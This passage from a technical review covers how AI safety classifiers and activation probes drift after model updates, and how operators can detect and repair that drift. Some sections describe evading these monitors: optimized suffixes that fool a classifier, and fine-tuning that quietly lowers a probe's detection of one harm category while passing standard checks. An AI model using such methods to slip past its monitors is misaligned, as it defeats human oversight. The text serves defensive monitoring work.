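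Leong warns that the detector responds to changes in scores, which can happen without any loss of accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm. The detector can also miss a real failure. Leong tested it on 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimized to fool one of the classifiers. That classifier scored most of them like ordinary harmless prompts, and the detector missed the change in 38 of 40 trials. In a separate test on 49 prompts that fooled the same classifier, comparing its scores with those of a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged 37.

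Leong also tried to adapt the classifiers automatically after an alarm, without new labels. The method, conformal prediction, gives each prompt a set of possible labels. It uses existing labeled examples to choose the sets so that a given share of them, such as 90%, contain the correct label. If a set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the classifier abstains. The 90% figure no longer holds once the traffic changes, so the method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts.

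This adaptation failed for three of the four classifiers, and nothing signaled the failure. To measure resemblance, Leong trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal vectors. The model separated them perfectly, so no old example seemed to resemble the new prompts and all received the same minimum weight, which is almost the same as no adaptation. For Llama Guard 3 on paraphrased requests, the share of sets containing the correct label fell by 71.5 percentage points, and adaptation recovered only 1.5 points.

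Compressing the vectors to 32 dimensions made the groups harder to separate and, on jailbreaks, raised the share of correct sets for Llama Guard 3 from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not measure the effect on other kinds of change. All the old examples in the test were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels also changed, which this kind of reweighting is not designed to handle.

### Stored benign prompts

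Re-scoring a stored reference set of prompts rules out a change in users as the cause of any change in scores. The most direct check is to count how many of those prompts now reach the threshold.

Shire and Kim propose another way to use the same scores, which they call the estimated-rate check:

1. Take the stored benign prompts that set the threshold T, and calculate the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of their old scores.
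2. Run the same prompts through the updated model, score them with the unchanged probe, and calculate the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁.
3. Treat both sets of scores as normal distributions and find the share of each that lies above T.
4. Divide the new share by the old one, and raise an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the ratio is

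G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Suppose the old scores have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a threshold of −0.2 flags 1% of them. The threshold is 2.53 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.57% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. After the update, the mean is −3.6 and the standard deviation is 1.7, so the threshold is only 2 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.28% of a normal distribution lies beyond it. That is about 4 times the old estimate, so the operator should expect the false-positive rate to have risen from 1% to about 4%. The normal curve underestimates the old rate because the scores in this example have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, but dividing one estimate by the other cancels some of that error.

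The estimate uses every score, whereas a count depends on about ten of them when there are 1,000 prompts and the target is 1%. However, the estimate assumes the distribution of scores has a particular shape.

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. They count a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubled or halved. On average, about 103 were damaged and the other 53 were sound. The AUROC rule in the table uses Duan's criteria and raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

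| Check | Prompts needed | Damaged cases flagged | Sound cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Benign and harmful, labeled | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | Benign | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct recount | Benign | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| KS test on benign scores | Benign | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule needs the most data and found only two of the damaged cases, because the ranking had mostly survived in the others.

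The KS test has the opposite problem, because it flags changes that hardly affect the threshold. With two sets of 1,000 scores, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. If benign scores are normally distributed and all rise by 0.16 standard deviations, the gap is 0.064, which triggers an alarm even though the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.5%. An operator who relied on this test would investigate almost half of the sound cases.

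The estimated-rate check and the recount performed about equally well, and an operator can calculate both from the same scores. Neither is exact. In the Qwen2.5 update, the estimated-rate check missed about two-thirds of the few damaged layers, and in the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it flagged two of the three sound layers. The 156 cases come from only seven updates, and layers of the same model tend to behave alike, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent cases. On the nine fine-tuning runs, the estimated-rate check flagged 96% of damaged cases, compared with 4% for the AUROC rule, and cleared 99% of sound ones.

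Comparing the two models' activations directly is an unreliable check. Shire and Kim used centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. Similarity between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models was at least 0.993 at every layer they measured, but the update tripled the false-positive rate. The measure does not take the probe or its threshold into account.

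A recount also gives the wrong rate if the stored prompts don't resemble real traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Without any update, one detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of benign prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. An operator who used only Dolly prompts would have measured about 5% and thought the detector was working as intended.

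To check a classifier that reads outputs, the operator first needs the new model to answer the stored prompts again, so that the classifier can score the new replies. The old replies would get the same scores however much the underlying model had changed.

### How many benign prompts are enough?

If the true false-positive rate is p, the rate measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 1% and 1,000 prompts, this is about 0.3 percentage points. A classifier whose true rate is still 1% will therefore usually measure between about 0.4% and 1.6%, so a measured 1.5% is weak evidence of a problem.

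To plan a check, the operator chooses the smallest change worth detecting, an acceptable risk of a false alarm, and the chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). NIST's *Sample sizes required* covers this calculation for a proportion. For a one-sided test, the number of prompts needed to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm risk and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power.

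| Change in false-positive rate | Benign prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | about 800 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 2,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 8,000 |

If the target rate is ten times lower, the check needs about ten times as many prompts, because the result depends mainly on how many prompts reach the threshold. Detecting a halving takes more prompts than detecting a doubling, because halving a 1% rate changes it by only half a percentage point, while doubling it changes it by a whole one. An operator who chooses the number of prompts only to detect a rise in false alarms may therefore have too few to notice that a classifier has failed open.

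The formula uses a normal approximation, which NIST accepts if the sample is expected to contain at least five flags. That means 500 prompts at a rate of 1%, or 5,000 at 0.1%. The formula also assumes that the old rate is known exactly, but the rate for a threshold set on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Running the same prompts through both models reduces this problem, because a prompt that scores unusually high on the old model often does so on the new one too. Near-duplicate prompts make the result less certain than the sample size suggests.

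### Labeled harmful prompts

Benign prompts cannot show directly whether the classifier still catches harmful ones. In the update that made Mistral's chat model fail open, benign and harmful scores fell together, so a recount on benign prompts would have revealed a problem, but not that detection had halved. The two kinds of score need not move together in other updates.

In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, the threshold flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If an update lowered the scores of one category, which makes up a tenth of all harmful prompts, until their distribution matched that of benign scores, detection in that category would fall from 75% to 1%. The benign scores wouldn't change, so neither the recount nor the estimated-rate check would raise an alarm. AUROC would fall by 0.048, just too little to trigger the AUROC rule.

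Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update could do a milder version of this on purpose. They fine-tuned a Mistral chat model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm while leaving its other behavior almost unchanged. They made 30 such models, with five training runs for each combination of three categories and two attack strengths. For one category at the greater strength, the probe's detection rate fell by at least 10 percentage points on three of the five models without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check.

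To catch such losses, the operator can keep a canary set of secret, labeled harmful prompts, run them through each new model, and measure how many the classifier flags at the threshold in use. Shire and Kim used 47 to 99 prompts per category and raised an alarm when the largest fall in detection in any category passed a limit. Under the stronger attack, this test caught all eight models that had lost at least 10 points of detection in the targeted category, both at the old threshold and at one reset on benign prompts. It raised no false alarms in 603 trials on clean updates, but Shire and Kim had chosen the limit to ensure that.

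The canary set was less accurate at measuring the size of the loss. Its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true figure in only five of nine cases. Shire and Kim also designed this check after seeing the results of the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it. A canary set tests only the categories it contains, and an attacker who obtains the prompts can make sure the classifier still flags them.

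The number of harmful prompts needed depends on how large a loss the operator wants to detect. With 50 prompts and a true-positive rate of 75%, the standard error is 6 points. By the same formula, detecting a fall to 65% with 80% power takes about 125 prompts in each category. If the rate halves, as in the Mistral update, the drop should be obvious with a few dozen prompts. Comparing results on the same prompts before and after the update reduces the noise, as it does with benign prompts.

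Results for each category matter because a good average can hide an almost complete failure in one of them. Tehabsim and colleagues tested 12 families of jailbreak on four models. On Llama 3, one detector caught an average of 74% per family at a 5% target, but only 0.2% of a family called SAA, which adds an optimized suffix to the request. The AUROC for that family was 0.918, so an operator who calculated AUROC for each family would still have missed the problem.

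A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks, because AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. For SAA prompts on Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.942 because the attacks scored higher than most benign prompts. But most of the attacks scored just below the threshold, so the detector caught only 11%. A slightly lower threshold caught all of them and raised the share of benign prompts flagged from 5.4% to 7.6%. When scores cluster this closely, even a small shift after an update could make the detector catch or miss a whole family of attacks.

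When a classifier reads outputs, a model update can make its test labels out of date. The new model may refuse a request that the old one answered, and the classifier is right not to flag a refusal. Somebody has to label the new replies before the operator can calculate a true-positive rate, so each check takes more work than it does for a classifier that reads only prompts.

### Testing a stream continuously

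A check after a release is a single test, but if an operator repeats it as each new result arrives, false alarms accumulate. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping windows of data are not independent, so the chance grows more slowly.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often drift checks raise false alarms on judges, which are language models that score other models' answers. The common practice is to compare a judge's recent scores with a baseline using a z-test at the 5% level, and to repeat the test after every new score. When nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential test on the same data raised one 3% of the time.

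Many sequential tests work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new item. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For example, if the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues and however often the operator looks.

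To detect a doubling of a 1% flag rate, the operator can double the stake after each flagged prompt and multiply it by 0.98/0.99 after each unflagged one. At a true rate of 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. At 2%, the stake tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 800 to 900 prompts on average. A single planned test with the same 5% false-alarm risk needs a similar number, 800, but allows only one look at the results.

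*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes using the same rule to monitor a single answer while a model writes it. The exact guarantee requires knowing how scores behave when nothing is wrong. Estimating the alarm limit from a calibration sample can make the test more sensitive, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability over the choice of sample.

Li used a sequential test to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the traffic. The operator stores a set of texts with human labels and has the current judge re-score one of them at regular intervals. The texts and labels never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the test had no input indicating the swap. It detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other,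 after about 500 and 555 items respectively.

Those results came from re-scoring one of 200 stored texts after every fifth live item. With 50 stored texts and a re-score after every twentieth item, the monitor caught only 4 of 60 changes on each dataset. Too few checks can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In another test, Li made the judge harsher, which made the product's answers look worse. With the smaller set, the monitor wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. These judges rated the quality of answers and summaries, but the same method could show when a supplier has changed the model behind a text classifier. It would not detect a change in the model that writes the texts being classified, because the stored texts stay the same.

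The guarantee for many of these tests applies only if the items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drawing stored prompts at random meets this condition, but live traffic often doesn't, because users send related prompts one after another and topics change during the day. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) applied a sequential test to the errors of models that forecast data such as weather and electricity use. At a nominal 5% false-alarm risk, about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial exchangeable data, the same test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Real changes in the data may explain some of the 135 alarms, but the test also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift when the errors came from the forecasting system itself, which adjusted as it ran.

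Other sequential tests check for a rise in errors rather than for any change in the data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a test that ignores harmless changes and controls false alarms whatever kind of change occurs. Monitoring errors directly requires labels for live items, which are scarce in safety work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a few labels with predictions, and *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that works without any labels. The label-free method depends on how well another model can predict the classifier's errors, and an update could make those predictions less reliable too.

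Han and Qu's experiment also shows the danger of letting an alarm adjust a system automatically. Each alarm made the forecasting system adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept it adapting at the faster rate, and at the worst point its error was about 12 times what it would have been without the speed-up. An alarm on live traffic is therefore a better reason to re-run the stored prompts than to change the threshold automatically.

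## How is a classifier recalibrated, and when is a new threshold not enough?

Once a check shows that a frozen classifier no longer works as intended, the operator can repair it in several ways, from changing its threshold to training a new classifier. After any repair, the operator should test the classifier again on prompts that were not used in the repair, just as an instrument is measured again after it is adjusted.

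### Re-setting the threshold

The easiest repair is to change only the threshold. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the unchanged probe and sets the threshold so that the target share of the prompts reaches it.

Suppose the old threshold was 1.2 and 41 of 1,000 stored prompts now reach it, so the false-positive rate is about 4.1%. The eleven highest new scores are 3.9, 3.6, 3.3, 3.1, 2.9, 2.8, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2. For a 1% target, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score, 2.3. If the tenth and eleventh scores were both 2.3, that threshold would flag eleven prompts, and the rule Shire and Kim use would raise it to 2.4, which flags nine.

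They tested this repair on the nine cases in the first part of their study, eight of which had failed closed. Averaged over many redraws of the prompts, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Benign prompts that had not been used to set the old threshold worked about as well, giving 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. The repair also worked for the small neural network they tried in place of the linear probe.

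Detection after a threshold re-set depends on how the update changed the scores. If the update only shifted or stretched all the scores, as in the earlier examples with normal distributions, a new threshold restores both error rates exactly. Mistral's change from base model to chat model was less simple. With the threshold re-set to 1%, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. On a second dataset, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other seven cases, it stayed close to its old level or rose.

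The averages also hide the sampling error of a single re-set, which with 1,000 prompts is about 0.3 percentage points at a 1% target. Berlin gives a rule for choosing a larger sample. To get within a fraction r of a target rate p, with about 95% confidence, the operator needs roughly

n = 4 / (r²p)

benign examples. Getting within a quarter of a 1% target takes 6,400, and getting within a quarter of a 0.1% target takes 64,000.

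An operator who must not exceed the target false-positive rate can choose a stricter threshold. With the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 prompt scores, the true rate has a 46% chance of being above 1%. Using the fifth-highest score cuts that chance to 3%. It also lowers the expected false-positive rate to 0.5% and, in the earlier example, lowers detection from 75% to about 66%.

The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic the operator chose the target for. An anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite found that matching on benign prompts from another source left the rate off target. Contamination in the stored prompts can ruin the new threshold, so the operator has to protect them from tampering.

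### A fixed scale for every release

Some classifiers feed several rules. A company might block a request at one score, alert an analyst at a lower one and only log the request at a lower one still. Customers may have written these rules themselves, and the supplier cannot edit them after each release. Cisco, where Berlin works, gives the example of a customer who has chosen to block about 1 in 1,000 benign requests. Retraining the detector should not change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000 without the customer knowing.

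Berlin's method leaves the customers' thresholds alone and changes the scores. For each release, the supplier scores a large benign sample and works out what share of it reaches each raw score. A fixed table then converts that share into the score that customers see:

| Share of benign items at or above the score | Score shown to customers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 |
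| 0.001% | 0.85 |

If 0.1% of benign items reached a raw score of 0.62 in the old release and 0.81 in the new one, customers see 0.50 for either raw score. Between the rows, the scale follows the logarithm of the rate, so customers see about 0.40 for a raw score that 0.3% of benign items reach.

Berlin tested the mapping on a credit-card fraud detector, fitting it on 59,706 benign transactions and checking it on another 139,315. At targets of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the measured rates were 10.05%, 1.02% and 0.1005%. At a target of 0.01%, the measured rate was 0.0093%, but that figure is based on 13 transactions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. It is also hard to reconcile with Berlin's remark that 24 benign transactions in the fitting sample shared the highest score. No threshold could separate those 24, so the lowest rate above zero in that sample would be 0.04%.

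The test covered only one detector, so it shows that the mapping is accurate on new data but not how it performs across a real series of releases. Like resetting the threshold, the mapping does not improve detection. Berlin recommends a separate comparison of the share of attacks each release catches at the same false-positive rate.

### Matching the flag rate on live traffic

An operator without stored benign prompts might use unlabeled traffic instead. If the old threshold flagged 1.7% of traffic, the operator can choose a new one that flags 1.7% under the updated model, a method called quantile matching.

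In Shire and Kim's test, 1% of the traffic was harmful before the update. When that share stayed the same afterward, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the share rose to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target on the main dataset, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts. When the share was 25%, the probe caught 4% to 5%.

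If the operator adjusts the threshold to keep the number of flags constant, a wave of attacks would make the classifier less sensitive. In the earlier example, a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones, or about 17 flags in 1,000 prompts when 10 are harmful. If the next 1,000 prompts include 50 harmful ones and the update has not changed any scores, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 3.4 to keep the number of flags at 17. The classifier would then catch only 34% of the harmful prompts.

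An operator can avoid this error by saving a sample of traffic and running the same prompts through both models, because the share of harmful prompts is then the same in both runs. But an operator who can store traffic could also have people remove the harmful prompts, which would leave a benign reference set.

### Re-estimating the probe's input statistics

Many probes standardize their input before scoring it. For each coordinate i of the activations, the probe subtracts a mean mᵢ and divides by a standard deviation sᵢ, both calculated on the training prompts. The score is

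Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ + b

After an update, the operator can recalculate the means and standard deviations on the new model and keep the weights and threshold. The new means add the same constant to every score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Only the new standard deviations can change the order of the scores.

The prompts used for recalibration must contain the same proportion of harmful prompts as the original training set. When Shire and Kim recalibrated a probe on its own training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate returned to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. When they used traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate rose to between 5 and 24 times the target. In eight of the nine cases, recalibrating on this traffic was worse than leaving the probe unchanged, and so was recalibrating on only benign prompts.

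A probe with a single input shows why. Suppose benign prompts average 0 on that input and harmful ones average 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. In a balanced training set the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 1.8, so a threshold of 2.326 lies 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. If the operator recalculates the statistics on benign prompts alone, the mean becomes 0 and the standard deviation 1. The same standardized threshold now corresponds to an input of 0.46, which 32% of benign prompts exceed, even though the model has not changed.

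This repair therefore needs more data than resetting the threshold and restores the target rate less accurately. There seems to be little reason to prefer it when benign prompts are available.

### Realigning the activations

None of these repairs helps much if the update has changed the probe's ranking of prompts. Duan tried to restore the ranking without new labels. The operator runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map that converts each new activation vector into an estimate of the old one. The frozen probe then scores the converted vector. The operator needs the old model, or its saved activations, to fit the map.

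Duan ordered the options from least to most effort: no repair, realignment, recalibration of the scores, a small classifier fitted on a few labels, and full retraining of the probe. An option succeeds if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or brings AUROC back above 0.70. In a set of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment succeeded in all the other 111.

The criterion is lenient, since a probe whose AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71, but most recoveries were much better. The personal-information probe, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The probe for harmful requests also returned to its old level. When Duan fitted the map on mismatched pairs of prompts or replaced it with a random rotation, AUROC got much worse, so the repair depended on matching the prompts correctly.

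Shire and Kim got less encouraging results with the same kind of repair. They fitted the map in two ways, applied it to 27 cases (nine from each part of their study, plus the nine fine-tuning runs), and measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Ridge regression, which fits any linear map but penalizes large coefficients, left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. The Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections, missed by that much in 13.

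Both results can be true because they concern different faults. Duan selected cells in which the ranking had deteriorated, and measured whether it recovered. In Shire and Kim's cases the ranking was still intact, so realignment had little to restore, and the remaining fault was the position of the scores relative to the threshold. A map can preserve the ranking and still put the scores in the wrong position. Ridge regression, for example, tends to predict values closer to the average than the true ones. If this made the benign scores 20% less spread out, a threshold meant to flag 1% of them would flag only 0.18%. If the harmful scores contracted around the same point, AUROC would not change.

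Duan's finding that no cell needed score recalibration is also weaker than it sounds. Recalibration preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot raise AUROC. By Duan's criterion, it therefore could not have succeeded where realignment failed, however far the threshold had moved.

An operator who realigns a probe should therefore set a new threshold on the realigned scores, using benign prompts that were not used to fit the map. Realignment also does not always restore the ranking. Shire and Kim cite a study of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models in which realignment closed much of the gap between a frozen probe and a refitted one, but sometimes fell short of the refitted probe or did worse than the frozen one.

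### Probes that read angles

Bakker and Louizos change the probe's input so that model updates affect it less. They choose a fixed set of prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angles between its activation vector and the anchors' vectors. They call this a relative representation. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, regardless of how many coordinates the model's activations have.

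They compared such probes with ordinary ones on XSTest before and after fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how much AUROC fell, as a range across four kinds of fine-tuning run.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Angles from one layer | Angles from six layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

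The six-layer version lost the least, but the anchors may not be the only reason. On the larger model, angles from one layer did worse than the ordinary probe in most runs, which suggests that much of the benefit came from combining layers. Running the anchors through the updated model did not reliably help, and the best results came from keeping their old activations. Rerunning them should have helped if anchors work because an update rotates all the activations together and so preserves the angles between them.

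Relative representations are most useful when a new model's activations have a different number of coordinates. A frozen linear probe cannot be used on such activations, which is why Shire and Kim left out the change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Bakker and Louizos moved probes between unrelated models, and only had to run the anchors, without labels, through the new one. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests, probes had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 after transfer. Transfer to some newer models was much worse, with an AUROC of 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B, although that estimate is imprecise because few of the model's replies were unsafe.

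Losses are larger at low false-positive rates. In a related test where each model judged the safety of its own replies, transfer lowered AUROC from 0.94 to 0.84 and the share of unsafe replies caught at a 10% false-positive rate from 82% to 61%. Bakker and Louizos did not test a frozen threshold, so the operator would still have to set a new one on each model.

### Correcting probabilities

A new threshold is not enough for an operator who uses the score as a probability, because moving the threshold leaves the scores unchanged. Two standard methods convert scores into probabilities, and both need labeled harmful and benign examples.

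Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

P(harmful | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

In the earlier example, with benign scores centered on 0 and harmful ones on 3, the right values for a balanced set are α = 3 and β = −4.5. A score of 2 then means an 82% chance of harm. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the same prompt scores 2.5 and the old curve gives 95%. Refitting the curve changes β to −6 and returns the estimate to 82%.

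Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The analyst sorts the labeled examples by score and averages neighboring values wherever they are out of order. If six examples in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the middle two are out of order, so the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression can fit a curve of any rising shape, but because it assumes so little, it needs more labels than Platt scaling to give a stable result.

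Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression repairs a damaged ranking. Platt scaling leaves the order unchanged as long as α is positive, and isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties. The two methods also don't set a false-positive rate. After correcting the probabilities, an operator who wants to flag 1% of benign prompts still has to find the threshold that 1% of them reach.

### Refitting the probe on labels

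If the ranking has deteriorated, the most dependable repair is to retrain the probe on the updated model. The operator runs the labeled training prompts through the new model, fits new weights to the new activations and sets a new threshold. For a probe that reads only prompts, the old labels are still correct, since an update does not change whether a request is harmful. Shire and Kim trained each of their probes on 3,200 prompts, and fitting a linear classifier to that many examples takes little computation. Realignment makes more sense when the operator no longer has the training data, or bought the probe from a supplier who will not share it. A classifier that reads outputs takes much more work to refit, because somebody has to label the new model's replies.

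Refitting recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC in Duan's sample of 42 cells, but it gained very little where the ranking had survived. Across 16 of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the typical improvement in AUROC was 0.002, so the operator could have just reset the threshold.

A refitted probe may be more accurate than the original. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes trained to recognize true statements made fewer errors on the chat-trained versions of OLMo 3 than on its base model, regardless of the number of labels. If this also holds for harmful requests, a probe for a chat model would need fewer labels than one for its base model to reach the same accuracy.

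Refitting is also the main remedy when the probe has stopped detecting one category of harm. No single threshold for all categories can solve that problem. If that category's scores have become indistinguishable from benign scores, a threshold low enough to catch 75% of it also flags 75% of benign prompts. To refit the probe, the operator needs new labeled examples from the affected category. These should not include the canary prompts, because a classifier trained on them would do well on them even if it missed other prompts of the same kind.

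### When the policy changes

A new policy changes the correct answers, so the old labels are no longer valid. Some safety classifiers, including Llama Guard, take a written policy as part of their input, so the operator can simply edit the text. But Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) found in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* that such classifiers overfit their training policies and adapt poorly to others. To address this, they varied the policies during training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat existing 8-billion-parameter classifiers on policies that were not in its training data.

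Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, correct the verdicts of an existing text classifier without changing its weights. The classifier is itself a language model, so it has activations of its own, and these may contain information that its verdict ignores. The method has four steps:

1. Label a set of prompts and replies according to the new policy.
2. Divide them by the classifier's verdict, because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing a violation and an "unsafe" one only by blocking something harmless.
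3. For each verdict, train a linear probe on the classifier's activations to estimate the chance that the verdict is wrong, and correct its probabilities with Platt scaling.
4. In use, reverse any verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

GPT-5-Nano, applying a written policy, supplied the labels. The results for one of their two datasets were:

| Classifier | Agreement with the policy, before → after | Missed violations now caught | Harmless items flagged, before → after |
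|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 86% → 93% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard | 91% → 93% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver | 79% → 92% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |

Agreement also rose for all three on the other dataset. Separate probes for the two verdicts beat a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons. Probes that used only the classifier's confidence caught fewer of the missed violations, so moving the classifier's threshold alone would probably have achieved less. The extra false alarms for Llama Guard 3 and Beaver would matter more in live traffic, where harmless items are far more common than in the test sets.

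The closest test of a changed policy added one clause, which made agreeing to help with a harmful request a violation even if the reply contained nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on this rule, and their detection rate was about 12 percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of the rules they were trained on. The correction reduced this gap to less than 2 points on the dataset in the table, but a gap remained on the other dataset. One clause is weak evidence about policy changes in general. The method also requires access to the classifier's activations, which a customer of a commercial moderation service does not have.

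### Full retraining

The most demanding repair is to change the weights of the classifier's own language model. A text classifier has no small probe on top to refit, so it may need this repair when a new underlying model writes in a style that the classifier has not seen. For example, Zhang and Ren's self-harm detectors improved after training on items from real logs.

Sandoval and Topcu tested how often a smaller repair, refitting the correcting probes, is enough. They took harm categories absent from the probes' training data, added them one at a time to a stream of traffic, and refitted the probes on newly labeled items after each alarm. The refitted probes met the acceptance standard in 79 of 100 such episodes, using a median of 600 labels. With all the available data, up to 3,720 labels, they met it in 87, and more labels did not help in the other 13.

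That standard was easy to meet. A repair could pass even if the share of violations caught was 5 percentage points lower than before the new category appeared and the share of harmless items flagged was 5 points higher. Only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs caught more violations than the probes they replaced. The acceptance test used 300 labeled items, so the measured detection rate had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, and some repairs probably passed or failed by chance.

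In one of the 13 failed episodes, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 itself on 480 labeled items, five times. The classifier caught 6.3 points more violations on average, but in four of the five runs it flagged too many harmless items to meet the standard. After they refitted the probes on the new weights, all five runs met the standard. Fine-tuning had improved detection but had also moved the classifier's operating point, as an update to the underlying model can, so an operator who retrains a classifier also has to recalibrate it.

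### Choosing a repair

The choice depends on which check failed. If several failed, the operator should repair the ranking before setting the threshold, because any change to the weights or the inputs changes the scores again.

| What has changed | Repair | What the operator needs | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false-positive rate has moved, but the ranking has held | Re-set the threshold, or refit the score mapping if several rules depend on it | Stored benign prompts, about 6,400 to get within a quarter of a 1% target | True-positive rate on the labeled canary set |
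| The ranking has deteriorated | Refit the probe, or realign it if the labels are unavailable, then set a new threshold. For a text classifier, fine-tune on the new model's text | Labeled training examples, or unlabeled prompts run through both models for realignment | Both error rates at the new threshold |
| Detection has failed for one category of harm | Refit with examples from that category, and fine-tune the classifier if that fails | New labeled examples from the category, kept separate from the canary set | True-positive rate in every category |
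| The policy has changed | Relabel under the new policy, then correct the verdicts as Sandoval and Topcu do, or retrain | Examples labeled under the new policy, and access to the classifier's activations or weights | Missed violations and false alarms under the new policy |

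## Where does the comparison with a physical sensor hold, and where does it fail?

Many of the checks and repairs described so far come from metrology, such as measuring a stored reference before and after an adjustment. Whether they suit classifiers depends on whether classifiers and instruments go wrong in similar ways.

### The case for the comparison

Shire and Kim assume that after an update, the operator can run any prompt through the new model and still has the benign prompts used to set the threshold, along with their old scores. The operator is then in nearly the same position as a technician whose instrument has just come back to the laboratory.

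| In a calibration laboratory | For a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Check standard | Reference set of benign prompts |
| As-left record from the last visit | Scores of those prompts when the operator set the threshold |
| As-found record, before any adjustment | Scores of the same prompts under the new model |
| Change in offset and gain | Change in the mean and standard deviation of the scores |
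| Adjustment | New threshold or score mapping |
| Overload or repair, after which the laboratory recalibrates whatever the date | Model update |

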